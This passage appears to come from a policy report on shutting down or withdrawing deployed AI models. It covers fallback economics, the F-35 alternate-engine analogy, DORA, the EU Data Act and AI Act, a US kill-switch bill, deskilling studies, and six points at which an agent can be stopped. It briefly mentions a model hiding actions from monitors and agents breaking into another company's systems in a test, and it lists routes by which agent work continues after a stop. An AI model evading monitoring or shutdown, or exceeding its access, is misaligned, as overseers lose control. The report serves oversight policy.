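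If every firm has a fallback ready, society is $12 million a year better off, but the firms themselves are $28 million worse off. They pay for the fallbacks and then go through an extra withdrawal, while most of the harm avoided would have fallen on other people. This is an externality, an effect that doesn't appear in the accounts of whoever causes it. A firm counts its own downtime, but not the delay its dependence causes before a public authority acts. Firms might even prefer to stay dependent, because dependence protects them from the regulator.

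If all the other firms were ready, one more firm would save $82,000 a year by being ready too, because the regulator would now act in both scares. A rule or subsidy might therefore be needed mainly to get firms started. A public subsidy of $28 million a year would compensate the firms and still leave the public $12 million better off, but it would also pay companies to reduce a danger they helped create.

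The case for public action depends on what readiness costs. Below $41,000 a year per firm, firms would buy it without help. Above $62,000, it isn't worth having even when we count the public's gain. Public action is therefore justified only if the cost is between these figures, and nobody has measured the actual cost.

*The AI Resilience Gap* observes that a single firm can't see a dependence shared across its industry or remove it through its own controls. Insurers could in principle charge firms for this dependence through premiums, but Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider for now. An exclusion leaves each firm to bear the losses from its own downtime, which gives it some reason to prepare, but the firm still isn't charged for making a regulator hesitate to shut a model down.

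### Why fallbacks lose their budget

Firms that pay for a fallback may later cancel it. If the chance of a withdrawal is 20 per cent each year, there is a 33 per cent chance of five years without one (0.8⁵). By then the users may have spent $205 million on a fallback they never needed. A manager who cancels it can report the saving at once and may have changed jobs before anybody needs the fallback.

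Several years without a withdrawal are only weak evidence that withdrawals are rare. If the true chance were 10 per cent a year, five years would still pass without one 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so a lower rate would make such a record less than twice as likely. Someone who at first thought 10 per cent and a lower rate equally likely should still give the 10 per cent rate a probability of at least 37 per cent after those five years.

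The American military has been through this with fighter engines, where the costs are much better documented than in AI.

### Two engine makers for one fighter

In the early 1980s, Pratt & Whitney supplied all the engines for the F-15 and F-16 fighters. The Air Force was unhappy with the company's prices and its slowness to fix problems, and a fault was especially dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative and made the two companies compete for orders every year. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), testimony by Congress's auditors, reports that in the first four years, the engines' whole-life costs came in about 21 per cent below the programme's original estimate.

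The original estimate may have been too high, which would exaggerate the saving. In *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012) instead compared prices with what a single supplier would probably have charged as it gained experience. They found savings of 11 to 18 per cent on engine purchases in this competition and a later one. They also report general agreement that the competition made both companies more responsive.

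The Pentagon planned from the start to have two interchangeable engines for the F-35, one from Pratt & Whitney and one from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. It had invested $722 million in the second engine before it signed a $2.1 billion development contract in August 2005, according to GAO. Analysts then disagreed about whether finishing the second engine would pay for itself.

| Estimate | Extra cost of a second engine | Saving needed to recover it |
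|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2007 | $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion | 10.3% to 12.3% |
| GAO, 2010 | $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion | 10.1% to 12.6% |
| Woolsey and colleagues | $8.8 billion | 18% of buying and support costs, or 40% of buying costs alone |

The lower figure in each GAO range for 2007 is for a 70/30 split of orders between the companies, and the higher figure is for an even split. Splitting orders raises costs because each factory makes fewer engines and improves more slowly. The later range comes from GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (March 2010).

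Much of the disagreement is about maintenance. GAO assumed that a second engine would add nothing to maintenance costs, but counted savings from competition on maintenance. Woolsey and colleagues added $4.6 billion for two sets of spare parts, engineers and software. On their figures, competition on purchases alone could not plausibly recover the investment. They found no data on how much competition saves on maintenance, so they couldn't say whether 18 per cent was realistic.

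Both break-even figures are about whether lower prices would pay for the second engine. They leave out the value of having aircraft that can fly when one engine is unsafe, which could be large. Woolsey and colleagues mention that the whole B-1B bomber fleet was grounded from December 1990 to February 1991, and that one engine problem affected two-thirds of the AV-8B fleet for up to a year.

The Pentagon tried to drop the second F-35 engine from 2006 onwards, but Congress kept funding it. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) describes how the Pentagon's argument changed. Its full comparison in 2007 slightly favoured one engine, and a partial update in 2009 slightly favoured two. In 2010 officials instead estimated that the second engine would cost $2.9 billion up to 2016, and called that unaffordable. They ended the contract in April 2011. In a letter to GAO, the Pentagon called the costs "significant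 and immediate" and the benefits "speculative", and noted that the main engine had performed well so far. GAO replied that if short-term costs always came first, it would be hard to justify competition at all. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* records a reasonable point in favour of the cancellation, that most military engines had only ever had one supplier.

On 23 June 2014, an F-35's engine broke apart during take-off and caused a fire, and the Pentagon grounded the fleet. Roll Call's *Senate Panel Asks Pentagon to ‘Reassess’ Alternate F-35 Engine Value* (2014) reports that senators then wanted the Pentagon to consider reviving the second engine. Pratt & Whitney said its repairs let the aircraft fly again within 25 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AIB Report on F-35A Engine Fire Released*. A grounding that short wouldn't by itself have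 justified spending billions of dollars on a second engine.

Later engine problems lasted longer. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2022) found that the Pentagon's target allowed engine trouble to keep up to 6 per cent of F-35s out of action, compared with 1 per cent or less for its other fighters, and that the Pentagon met this target in only one month out of 14. Dust had worn the coating on turbine blades faster than expected, and workshops couldn't repair engines quickly enough. A second type of engine might have helped, but it might also have worn badly in dust, and it would have needed its own workshops and spare parts.

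### How far the comparison holds for AI

A second AI provider should be much cheaper to keep than a second engine maker. The Pentagon had to pay to develop an engine that had no other customers, whereas investors have already paid for several competing AI models. A bank only has to connect to a second one and keep it ready.

On the other hand, engineers designed the two F-35 engines to fit the same aircraft, while nobody designs AI models to be interchangeable. Engines also stay in service for about 30 years, which leaves decades to recover the cost of a second one, but a bank may have to test its substitute model again within months. The bank also expects its second model to take over everything. With half the F-35 fleet on each engine, a grounding would have left the other half flying, but those aircraft could not have done all the work of the grounded ones.

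The most important difference is who pays. The Pentagon would have bought the second engine, decided when to ground the aircraft, and gone without them while they were grounded, so it had every reason to count all the benefits, yet it still cancelled the engine. With AI, the firm that pays for a fallback is neither the regulator who needs it nor the public it protects, so without outside pressure we should expect firms to spend even less on one.

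## Rules that require substitutes and exit plans

Laws can press firms to spend more on fallbacks when they would otherwise spend too little. Some rules require banks to plan for the loss of a supplier. Others make it easier to switch suppliers, or give someone the power to stop a system. A few scholars also want to limit how much of a market one algorithm can serve. The table sorts these rules by what they act on.

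| Acts on | Main example | Status in late 2026 | Effect on the cost of withdrawal, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit planning | EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Applies since January 2025 | A substitute starts sooner (s) and is more likely to work |
| Switching | EU Data Act | Applies since September 2025 | A substitute costs less to adopt (m) |
| Power to stop | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or later | None directly, unless the stop can be narrower or shorter |
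| Market share | An academic proposal from 2022 | Not law | Less work stops at once, and rivals need less spare capacity |

### Plans for leaving a provider

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU. It covers computer services in general, so *The AI Resilience Gap* treats an AI model that supports a financial service as subject to the same duties as any other technology. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for each outside service that supports a critical or important function. A bank has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data, and test the plan. Under Article 29, it must consider before signing a contract whether the provider would be hard to replace. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several providers, though it may still choose just one.

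A good exit plan for the bank's loan agent gets the slow work of approval and testing done before the model is withdrawn. DORA also requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, in which the old provider keeps the service running while the customer moves. This period would help in a contract dispute, but not if a government orders the model shut down immediately. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

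Article 42 of DORA also lets national supervisors, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using a critical provider's service until the provider deals with the identified risks. Supervisors must first consider whether stopping would endanger the firms' operations, so an order is easier to justify if the firms have exit plans that work.

This power covers only providers that the EU has designated as critical. The EU named 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list.

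Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The finance ministry's first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Regulators can require these companies to run scenario tests and undergo expert reviews, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The companies must also submit an annual self-assessment and prepare for an orderly end to their services, including a transfer to another supplier where that applies.

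None of the four is mainly an AI developer, though Google and Microsoft both sell access to models. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). In April it criticised the finance ministry for not committing to that date (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The ministry could still add AI developers, because the law does not limit the number of designations (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*).

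Overseeing a provider may make its service more reliable, but it doesn't give banks a substitute, and it might even encourage them to depend on the provider more. The FCA stresses that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency planning.

The Bank of England has repeatedly warned about dependence on a few suppliers. In November 2026, after outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, it said financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). One of its expert panels, which includes employees of Amazon and Microsoft, expects firms' use of AI to grow faster than their ability to replace AI providers (Börsen-Zeitung, *Bank of England*). But the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, doesn't think regulation is the right place to start and wants "credible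 points of intervention" first (The Straits Times, *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*).

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has also warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers. In an October 2025 report, it suggested ways to monitor how critical, concentrated and replaceable these suppliers are, and found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring.

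Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) summarises answers from 196 British financial firms. Many firms described their cloud services as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested exit plans. The three largest suppliers of model access accounted for 54 per cent of firms' reported relationships with such suppliers.

An untested plan can satisfy an inspector who looks only at documents. The bank could name a rival's model, attach the price list, and record that managers discussed it once a year. *The AI Resilience Gap* adds that one team often checks whether a model is accurate and fair while another plans for interruptions, and the two teams rarely share a register. British rules also require firms to set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate. If the bank measures that limit only in hours of downtime,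 an unnoticed decline in the model's quality will never breach it.

### Checking that a substitute would work

An inspector can learn more from the bank's bills than from its exit plan. If the second provider's records show its model handled 3,000 loan files last quarter, the account, permissions and software connections work. The inspector can also ask for the current security approval, any contract that reserves capacity, and a list of the models used in each product.

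These records don't show whether the second model can take over everything. To find out, the inspector has to make the bank switch without warning, on a day and with files the inspector chooses. If the bank chooses, it will probably pick a quiet day and easy files. The inspector should record how long the switch took, how much of the important work the bank finished, and how many serious errors it made. These measurements correspond roughly to s and q in the formula.

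A regulator can test a random sample of firms instead of all of them. Suppose it tests 100 of the 1,000 identical firms in the earlier example, and 59 fallbacks work. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share of working fallbacks is between about 49 and 69 per cent. In the invented $10 million example, a withdrawal would then cost between about $160 million and $200 million, and the threshold would be between 16 and 20 per cent. The regulator would have a measured estimate of C before an emergency, which is useful even if it never punishes a firm that fails the test.

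Testing firms one at a time can't show whether they all plan to use the same spare capacity. If 600 of the 1,000 firms name one provider as their fallback and it has room for 200, the other 400 will have no fallback, although each might pass its own test. A regulator can find the shortfall by adding up the plans. DORA already makes firms keep a register of their technology contracts, and British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *uk designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The register and the reports won't help much unless they name each firm's fallback as well as its main supplier.

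Regulators can verify a substitute model's speed and capacity in advance much better than they can verify its safety, because faults it shares with the original model are harder to check for. A public institute could try each known attack on all the leading models and publish which models are vulnerable to it, so that banks don't each have to repeat the tests. But the fault that eventually leads to a withdrawal may be one that nobody has thought to test for.

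### The right to switch

The EU Data Act is mainly about cloud services. A customer who wants to leave never has to give more than two months' notice, and the provider then normally has up to 30 days to help with the move. If that is technically unfeasible, the move can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching.

The Act covers access to AI models only if that access counts as a "data processing service", which the Act defines roughly as on-demand network access to shared computing resources that scale with the customer's needs. A model that the bank reaches over the internet and pays for by use probably qualifies. The bank could then take its prompts, its stored notes and the model's past answers when it leaves. But providers don't have to hand over trade secrets or their own intellectual property, which probably includes the weights of a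 fine-tuned model.

The most demanding rule requires providers to help customers who switch reach "functional equivalence", meaning that the new service delivers "a materially comparable outcome in response to the same input" for the features both services share. This would be an ambitious standard for two language models, but the rule applies only to providers of basic computing infrastructure. It would therefore be more useful to a bank moving its own copy of an open-weight model between rented servers than to one moving its loan agent from Claude to ChatGPT's models.

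A right to switch mostly lowers m, and in the invented example even free adoption lowered the threshold by only 2 percentage points. A bank that waits until the withdrawal to use this right gains even less, because moving takes 30 days, which is as long as the withdrawal lasts.

Regulators could check compliance by having a provider export a real customer's data and having a rival try to load it. Without such a test, a provider can offer an export button that produces files no other company's software can use.

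The American government uses its power as a customer to get similar terms. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal AI contracts to protect agencies from being locked in to one seller, for example through terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and disclosing prices. An agency could test these terms with a trial transfer before making the final payment. The memorandum exempts AI for national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

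Woodward and Rogoyski propose a different protection, in which countries without a leading AI developer negotiate guarantees of access with countries that have one. A guarantee would make a British hospital's access to an American model more secure, but could also make the American government less willing to withdraw the model if it were dangerous. An exception for safety, with an agreed notice period when the danger allows one, would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

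### Powers to order a stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, so that the person overseeing the system can halt it in a safe state. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk, so the bank's loan agent would probably need such a button or an equivalent. The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as lending, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

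Only the bank can press this button, and Perez points out that no public authority has the power to. But authorities can order companies to withdraw or recall high-risk systems. Article 93 also lets the European Commission make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw it, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the closest power in the AI Act to what the regulator in the opening example would need.

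Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies from several countries and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, one Californian law, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a running system. The other four apply to a service or its use. In California, for instance, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled a system's ability to label AI-made content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

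Perez considers all seven incomplete because none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when the system may resume. Coordination matters for the bank because its agent, the agent's tools and the model may run on different companies' machines. If the provider stops the model, payments the agent has already ordered may still go through. EU law requires the companies to notify one another, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

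The law also leaves much of the judgment to the companies. Under Article 26, a bank must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used according to the provider's instructions. The bank often can't inspect the model. It could comply by recording each month that it saw no reason to suspend.

In Perez's incident data, legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases where somebody could have stopped a system but didn't. Perez counted harms from fabricated media as legal gaps, which raised the share. For AI agents, the missing element was usually technical.

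A power to stop can lower C by allowing a smaller interruption, though it doesn't make any substitute better. Suppose all the danger in the invented example comes from a tenth of the model's use. Suspending only that part for 30 days costs $30 million instead of $300 million, and the threshold without a substitute falls from 30 to 3 per cent. If clear conditions for resuming end a full withdrawal after 10 days instead of 30, the cost falls from $300 million to $100 million. Perez recommends emergency orders that name the activity to stop, expire unless the authority renews them, and state what must happen before service resumes.

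In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July 2026, but it had not become law when Perez wrote in early October. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if their operator earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Operators would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend a specific account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. If "the technology" means a single model, a new model would be exempt in its first year because it had no earlier revenue, but the bill lets officials revise the definitions.

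The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". These include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so the Secretary couldn't act on laboratory evidence alone. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test in July 2026, and lawyers could dispute whether that was a covered incident.

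The bill comes close to requiring fallbacks. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider whether operators should be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary doesn't have to require fallbacks, and the bill places no duty on the hospital or bank that would need the backup. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would similarly have made developers consider disruption to critical infrastructure. Under both bills, C would be a factor in the decision, but neither bill would do much to reduce it.

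The bill would require officials to verify, by audit, remote data or inspection, that a company had carried out a shutdown order. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. That might not deter a provider that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its model, because its daily earnings would exceed the fine, though the government could also go to court. A company might demonstrate its switch on a test server every year and still have customers who could not cope with a real shutdown. According to *AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

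### Limits on market share

Geer and colleagues wanted to keep any one operating system on fewer than half of the computers in a critical industry. For algorithms, Hedden and Raghavan quote a proposal to make it illegal for one company, or its algorithm, "to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending". The proposal comes from *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, which is about fairness, not shutting models down. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer usually isn't a serious moral wrong, but becomes one if the same algorithm excludes a person from a broad range of opportunities. They add that different algorithms based on the same data can also do this, so limiting one company's share might not be enough even to prevent this unfairness.

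A limit on market share would reduce the spare capacity that rivals need. If the largest provider had 30 per cent of the market, the others would need 43 per cent spare capacity to replace it, compared with 122 per cent on Menlo Ventures' figures. But the withdrawal threshold wouldn't necessarily fall, because H shrinks along with C when the harm depends on the number of users.

American banking law has a limit of this kind. Since 1994, a bank generally can't buy a bank in another state if the purchase would give it more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. It can still grow past 10 per cent by attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase has. The limit also has an exception for failing banks, so regulators let JPMorgan buy First Republic when it failed in 2023. Regulators might waive a limit on AI providers in an emergency too, since the largest provider could be the only one with enough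 capacity to serve the customers of a rival that had stopped operating.

A regulator enforcing a limit would have to decide what to count. Menlo estimates that Anthropic has 55 per cent of business spending on model access, but Marshall's survey of agent platforms found no provider near half. Under a 50 per cent limit on spending, Anthropic would have to give up about a tenth of its business, and the customers it turned away would have to pay to switch from a model that nobody had found dangerous. A provider could also comply on paper by licensing its model to another company to sell under a different name.

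### Objections to these rules

Rules about technology can lock in standards that become outdated. An interface that every provider has to support in 2026 may work badly for the agents of 2028. *The AI Resilience Gap* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write AI-specific rules, partly because the technology changes within months. Regulators can avoid much of this problem by requiring a result instead of a method, although results are harder to check than interfaces. For example, they could require a bank to resume its most urgent lending within a day, with serious errors below an agreed rate, and let the bank decide how.

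Fixed costs also favour large firms. The earlier estimate of $60,000 for adapting prompts by hand is 6 per cent of a $1 million AI bill, but more than a small lender's bill of $50,000. Small AI developers may struggle too, because banks will prefer a fallback provider that can answer a long regulatory questionnaire. The rule could then send most of the fallback business to the two or three largest developers.

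Lawmakers usually exempt small firms from some or all of these rules. DORA has lighter duties for the smallest firms, and the Kill Switch Act would exempt companies below its revenue limit. This is reasonable while the exempt firms account for only a small part of C. But if 1,000 small lenders buy the same loan software, they could all stop at once, and it would make more sense to require the software company to keep one tested fallback for all of them.

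Developers may object that such rules interfere with product design. If the bank must be able to replace its model, it may avoid any feature that only one provider offers, and developers will have less reason to invent them. A rule can limit this effect by covering only the work that must continue in an emergency, so the bank can still use special features for everything else. Nobody has measured how much such a rule would reduce innovation.

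Stop controls create a security problem, because an attacker could impersonate an official and shut down a hospital's software. Perez therefore wants each system to verify who is giving the order and whether they have the authority, using a mechanism that the AI agent can't alter.

### Keeping a minimum service without AI

Perez also proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going when their AI stops. They would have to provide only a defined minimum, such as assessing which patients are most urgent, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. Each sector would set its own level. The supervising authority would need a similar plan so that it doesn't depend on the systems it may have to shut down.

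According to Perez, none of the existing rules on emergencies and recovery requires the ability to provide the service without AI. Under DORA, a bank could name a second AI model as its alternative to the first and employ nobody who can review a loan by hand.

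## Why several providers do not make a general shutdown easy

A bank that names a second AI model as its fallback can cope with losing the first, but not both. In the invented $10 million example, a tested substitute cuts the cost of a 30-day withdrawal from $300 million to $95 million, and the threshold from 30 to 9.5 per cent. A general shutdown also removes the substitute, which returns the cost to $300 million and the threshold to 30 per cent.

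A government might order a general shutdown because all the leading models share a fault, or because any sufficiently capable model is dangerous. Suppose the order stops four services like the one in the example, at a total cost of $1.2 billion. If each service could separately cause $1 billion of harm, cost and harm both quadruple and the threshold is still 30 per cent. But if the four together could cause only one $1 billion harm, the shutdown costs more than the harm it could prevent, however strong the evidence of danger.

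Only a fallback that doesn't use AI lowers this cost. Suppose staff and older software can take over after 2 days, deliver half the value, and cost $10 million to bring into use. A shutdown then costs $170 million for one service: $20 million for the first 2 days, $140 million for the value lost after that, and $10 million for the fallback.

| Arrangement | Withdrawing one model | General shutdown |
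|---|---|---|
| One provider, no manual procedure | $300 million (30%) | $300 million (30%) |
| Several providers, no manual procedure | $95 million (9.5%) | $300 million (30%) |
| One provider and a manual procedure | $170 million (17%) | $170 million (17%) |
| Several providers and a manual procedure | $95 million (9.5%) | $170 million (17%) |

So far, having several providers makes a general shutdown neither easier nor harder. It would make one harder if it led people to rely more on AI, let manual skills fade, or made developers harder to stop.

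### Handing over more work

An institution that trusts its backups can reasonably give AI more to do. If users hand over twice as much work, the service is worth $20 million a day. Withdrawing one model then costs $170 million with the substitute, still less than the original $300 million. A general shutdown costs $600 million, and the threshold for ordering one doubles to 60 per cent unless the possible harm has grown too.

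The political scientist Scott Sagan described a similar effect in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that more guards at nuclear sites may produce less security. He gave three reasons. The guards may all share the same fault, they may leave the work to one another, and people who feel safer may take more risks ("overcompensation"). In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three reasons.

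The space shuttle is an example of overcompensation. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals. Managers knew that hot gas was eroding the first seal on some flights, but kept flying partly because they counted on the second. Both seals failed on Challenger in 1986.

Nobody seems to have measured whether firms with a second AI provider hand over more work than firms with one. Firms may hand over more work because AI is cheap, whether or not they have a second provider. The Pentagon built much of its Maven system around Claude when it had no other approved model, so people can become very dependent on a model without the reassurance of a backup.

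### Whether people lose the skill

The best evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which software can mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. Scientific American reports that the researchers suggest doctors who use such tools continuously may become less motivated and focused. But the study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

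*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after the period ended. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but showed no significant change once it was gone.

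Both results could be right. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A true ratio of about 0.8 would fit both, though the studies counted different growths. The software hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

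Beginners who rely on AI may never learn the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A tutor designed to support learning removed most of the harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers carried out a learning task. Those who used AI scored 17 per cent lower than the others in a test without it, and weren't significantly faster at the task.

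Even a few minutes of AI help can leave people doing worse once it is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which some adults had GPT-5 for a series of fraction problems and lost it without warning for the last three. In the better controlled experiment, they solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who worked without AI throughout. Those who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, but participants chose how to use it, so the difference may have other causes.

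Managers could also misjudge how well their staff would cope without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles systematically did better with AI than they later did alone, so their results with AI overstated how well they would do without it.

The evidence that using AI weakens people's skills is mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI increased what students learned in one session by about a quarter, and a smaller benefit remained a week later. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the work of less experienced programmers improved in the short run, according to a study cited in *Beyond Code* (2025). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the recent experiments, including those by Bastani, by Liu, and by Shen and Tamkin, don't establish lasting skill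 loss.

Over many years, staff turnover may matter more than forgetting. If a tenth of the trained staff leave each year and their replacements learn the job only with AI, 59 per cent of the original staff remain after five years and 35 per cent after ten. If the manual procedure's value falls in proportion to that share, a general shutdown after ten years costs about $261 million and the threshold is 26 per cent, most of the way back to 30 per cent.

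A bank with a single provider would lose the same people. A second provider makes this worse only if it makes the bank's managers feel safe enough to stop training anyone to work without AI.

### Stopping developers who compete

A general shutdown also requires every developer to stop. Suppose two developers each earn $100 million a month, and one stops for a month because it thinks its models may be dangerous. It loses $100 million. If half its customers switch to its rival for good, it also loses $50 million every month afterwards, and the rival gains that amount. If both stop, each loses $100 million but neither takes the other's customers. Each would therefore like the other to stop first.

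Good substitutes make this problem worse. Customers with a tested fallback can switch in a day, so a withdrawal disrupts them less. But a developer that stops alone also loses them sooner, which makes a voluntary withdrawal more expensive for the developer.

Developers do take their rivals into account. Perez reports that in its safety policy of July 2026, Anthropic sets out three scenarios for what competitors are doing and promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two of them. The policy doesn't cover models already running. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints for the whole industry, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that this proposal also concerns the pace of development and doesn't specify who would stop a model in use.

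*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes one reason for refusing to stop, the belief that building AGI first would settle the contest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The paper argues that misuse and other catastrophic risks would remain even if the system did what its makers wanted. If developers accepted this, they would have less to gain from a rival's pause, though they would still want its customers.

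If an order binds all developers, none of them has to fear losing customers to the others. In June 2026, while Fable 5 was out of service, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the American government's request. So one government can hold back two rivals at once, at least briefly. But the American government has much less influence over a Chinese developer, and neither it nor the Chinese government can recall open-weight models that people already run on their own machines.

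### The case for a single provider

With a single provider, inspectors would have one company to watch, officials would need to issue only one order, and no rival could take the customers. Researchers have debated this mainly for projects to develop AGI, which is different from withdrawing a model that hospitals already use.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a central project keep measuring how hard it is to align powerful AI with what people intend. If the project recognised early that it was failing, it might be able to halt before a catastrophe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies may be less safe than a national or allied project, because they face pressure from competitors and shareholders to release quickly and don't bear all of the harm they risk causing. It also warns that people may not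 accept one company or country making decisions for all of humanity.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose centralising Western AGI development. They agree that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might speed up in response. The United States might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment if it had justified the project as a way to beat China. A single project could protect its models better against theft, but it would attract more determined thieves, and a stolen copy would keep running after a shutdown. Competitors also have the expertise and motive to expose each other's malpractice, and inspectors of a single project would not have that help.

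Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because of the power it would have. It could keep its best systems for itself, and a small group inside it would find it easier to seize control of the state. Legal checks might help, but they are easier to reverse than competition. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress were fast enough. However, a Forethought research note tentatively supports a single international project and includes a draft treaty for one.

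A single switch is also expensive to use. With one provider and no manual procedure, every withdrawal is in effect a general shutdown, which is worthwhile only if the probability of harm exceeds 30 per cent. Suppose a regulator faces ten scares, each with a 20 per cent probability of $1 billion of harm, and nine of them concern only one provider's model. With several providers and tested substitutes, the regulator acts in those nine cases and gains $105 million each time. With one provider, it doesn't act in any of them, so it gains nothing from being able to stop that provider easily. The Pentagon came close to this position with Claude and needed 220 days to stop using it.

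The balance changes if the harm would be catastrophic. A regulator facing a $1 trillion loss would order a general shutdown whether it cost $170 million or $300 million, so the difficulty of stopping every developer could outweigh everything else. The case for one provider is therefore strongest for the future systems its supporters mostly have in mind, which would also give their owner the most power.

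### Stopping AI at several points

Perez proposes a way to stop AI that would work even when there is more than one provider. An agent's work passes through machines and services that different companies control, so he wants the law to require each company to be able to stop its part when ordered. He distinguishes six points at which the work could be stopped.

| Where to stop | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
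|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already given | The provider |
| The agent's links to tools | Attempts to use another tool or route | The customer |
| The server that runs the agent's program | The same program, restarted elsewhere | The customer or a cloud company |
| The servers that run the model | The agent's program and requests already sent | The provider |
| The chips | Work on chips already sold, since export controls cover only buying them | The chip maker or a regulator |
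| The power supply | Effects outside the machine, such as payments already placed | The electricity company or data centre |

Acting at a single point is not enough to shut an agent down, so Perez wants everyone involved to agree on a plan before the agent goes into use. He cites the coalition of volunteers that fought Conficker, a computer worm from 2008. One participant recalled that the coalition couldn't force members to do anything because they would quit.

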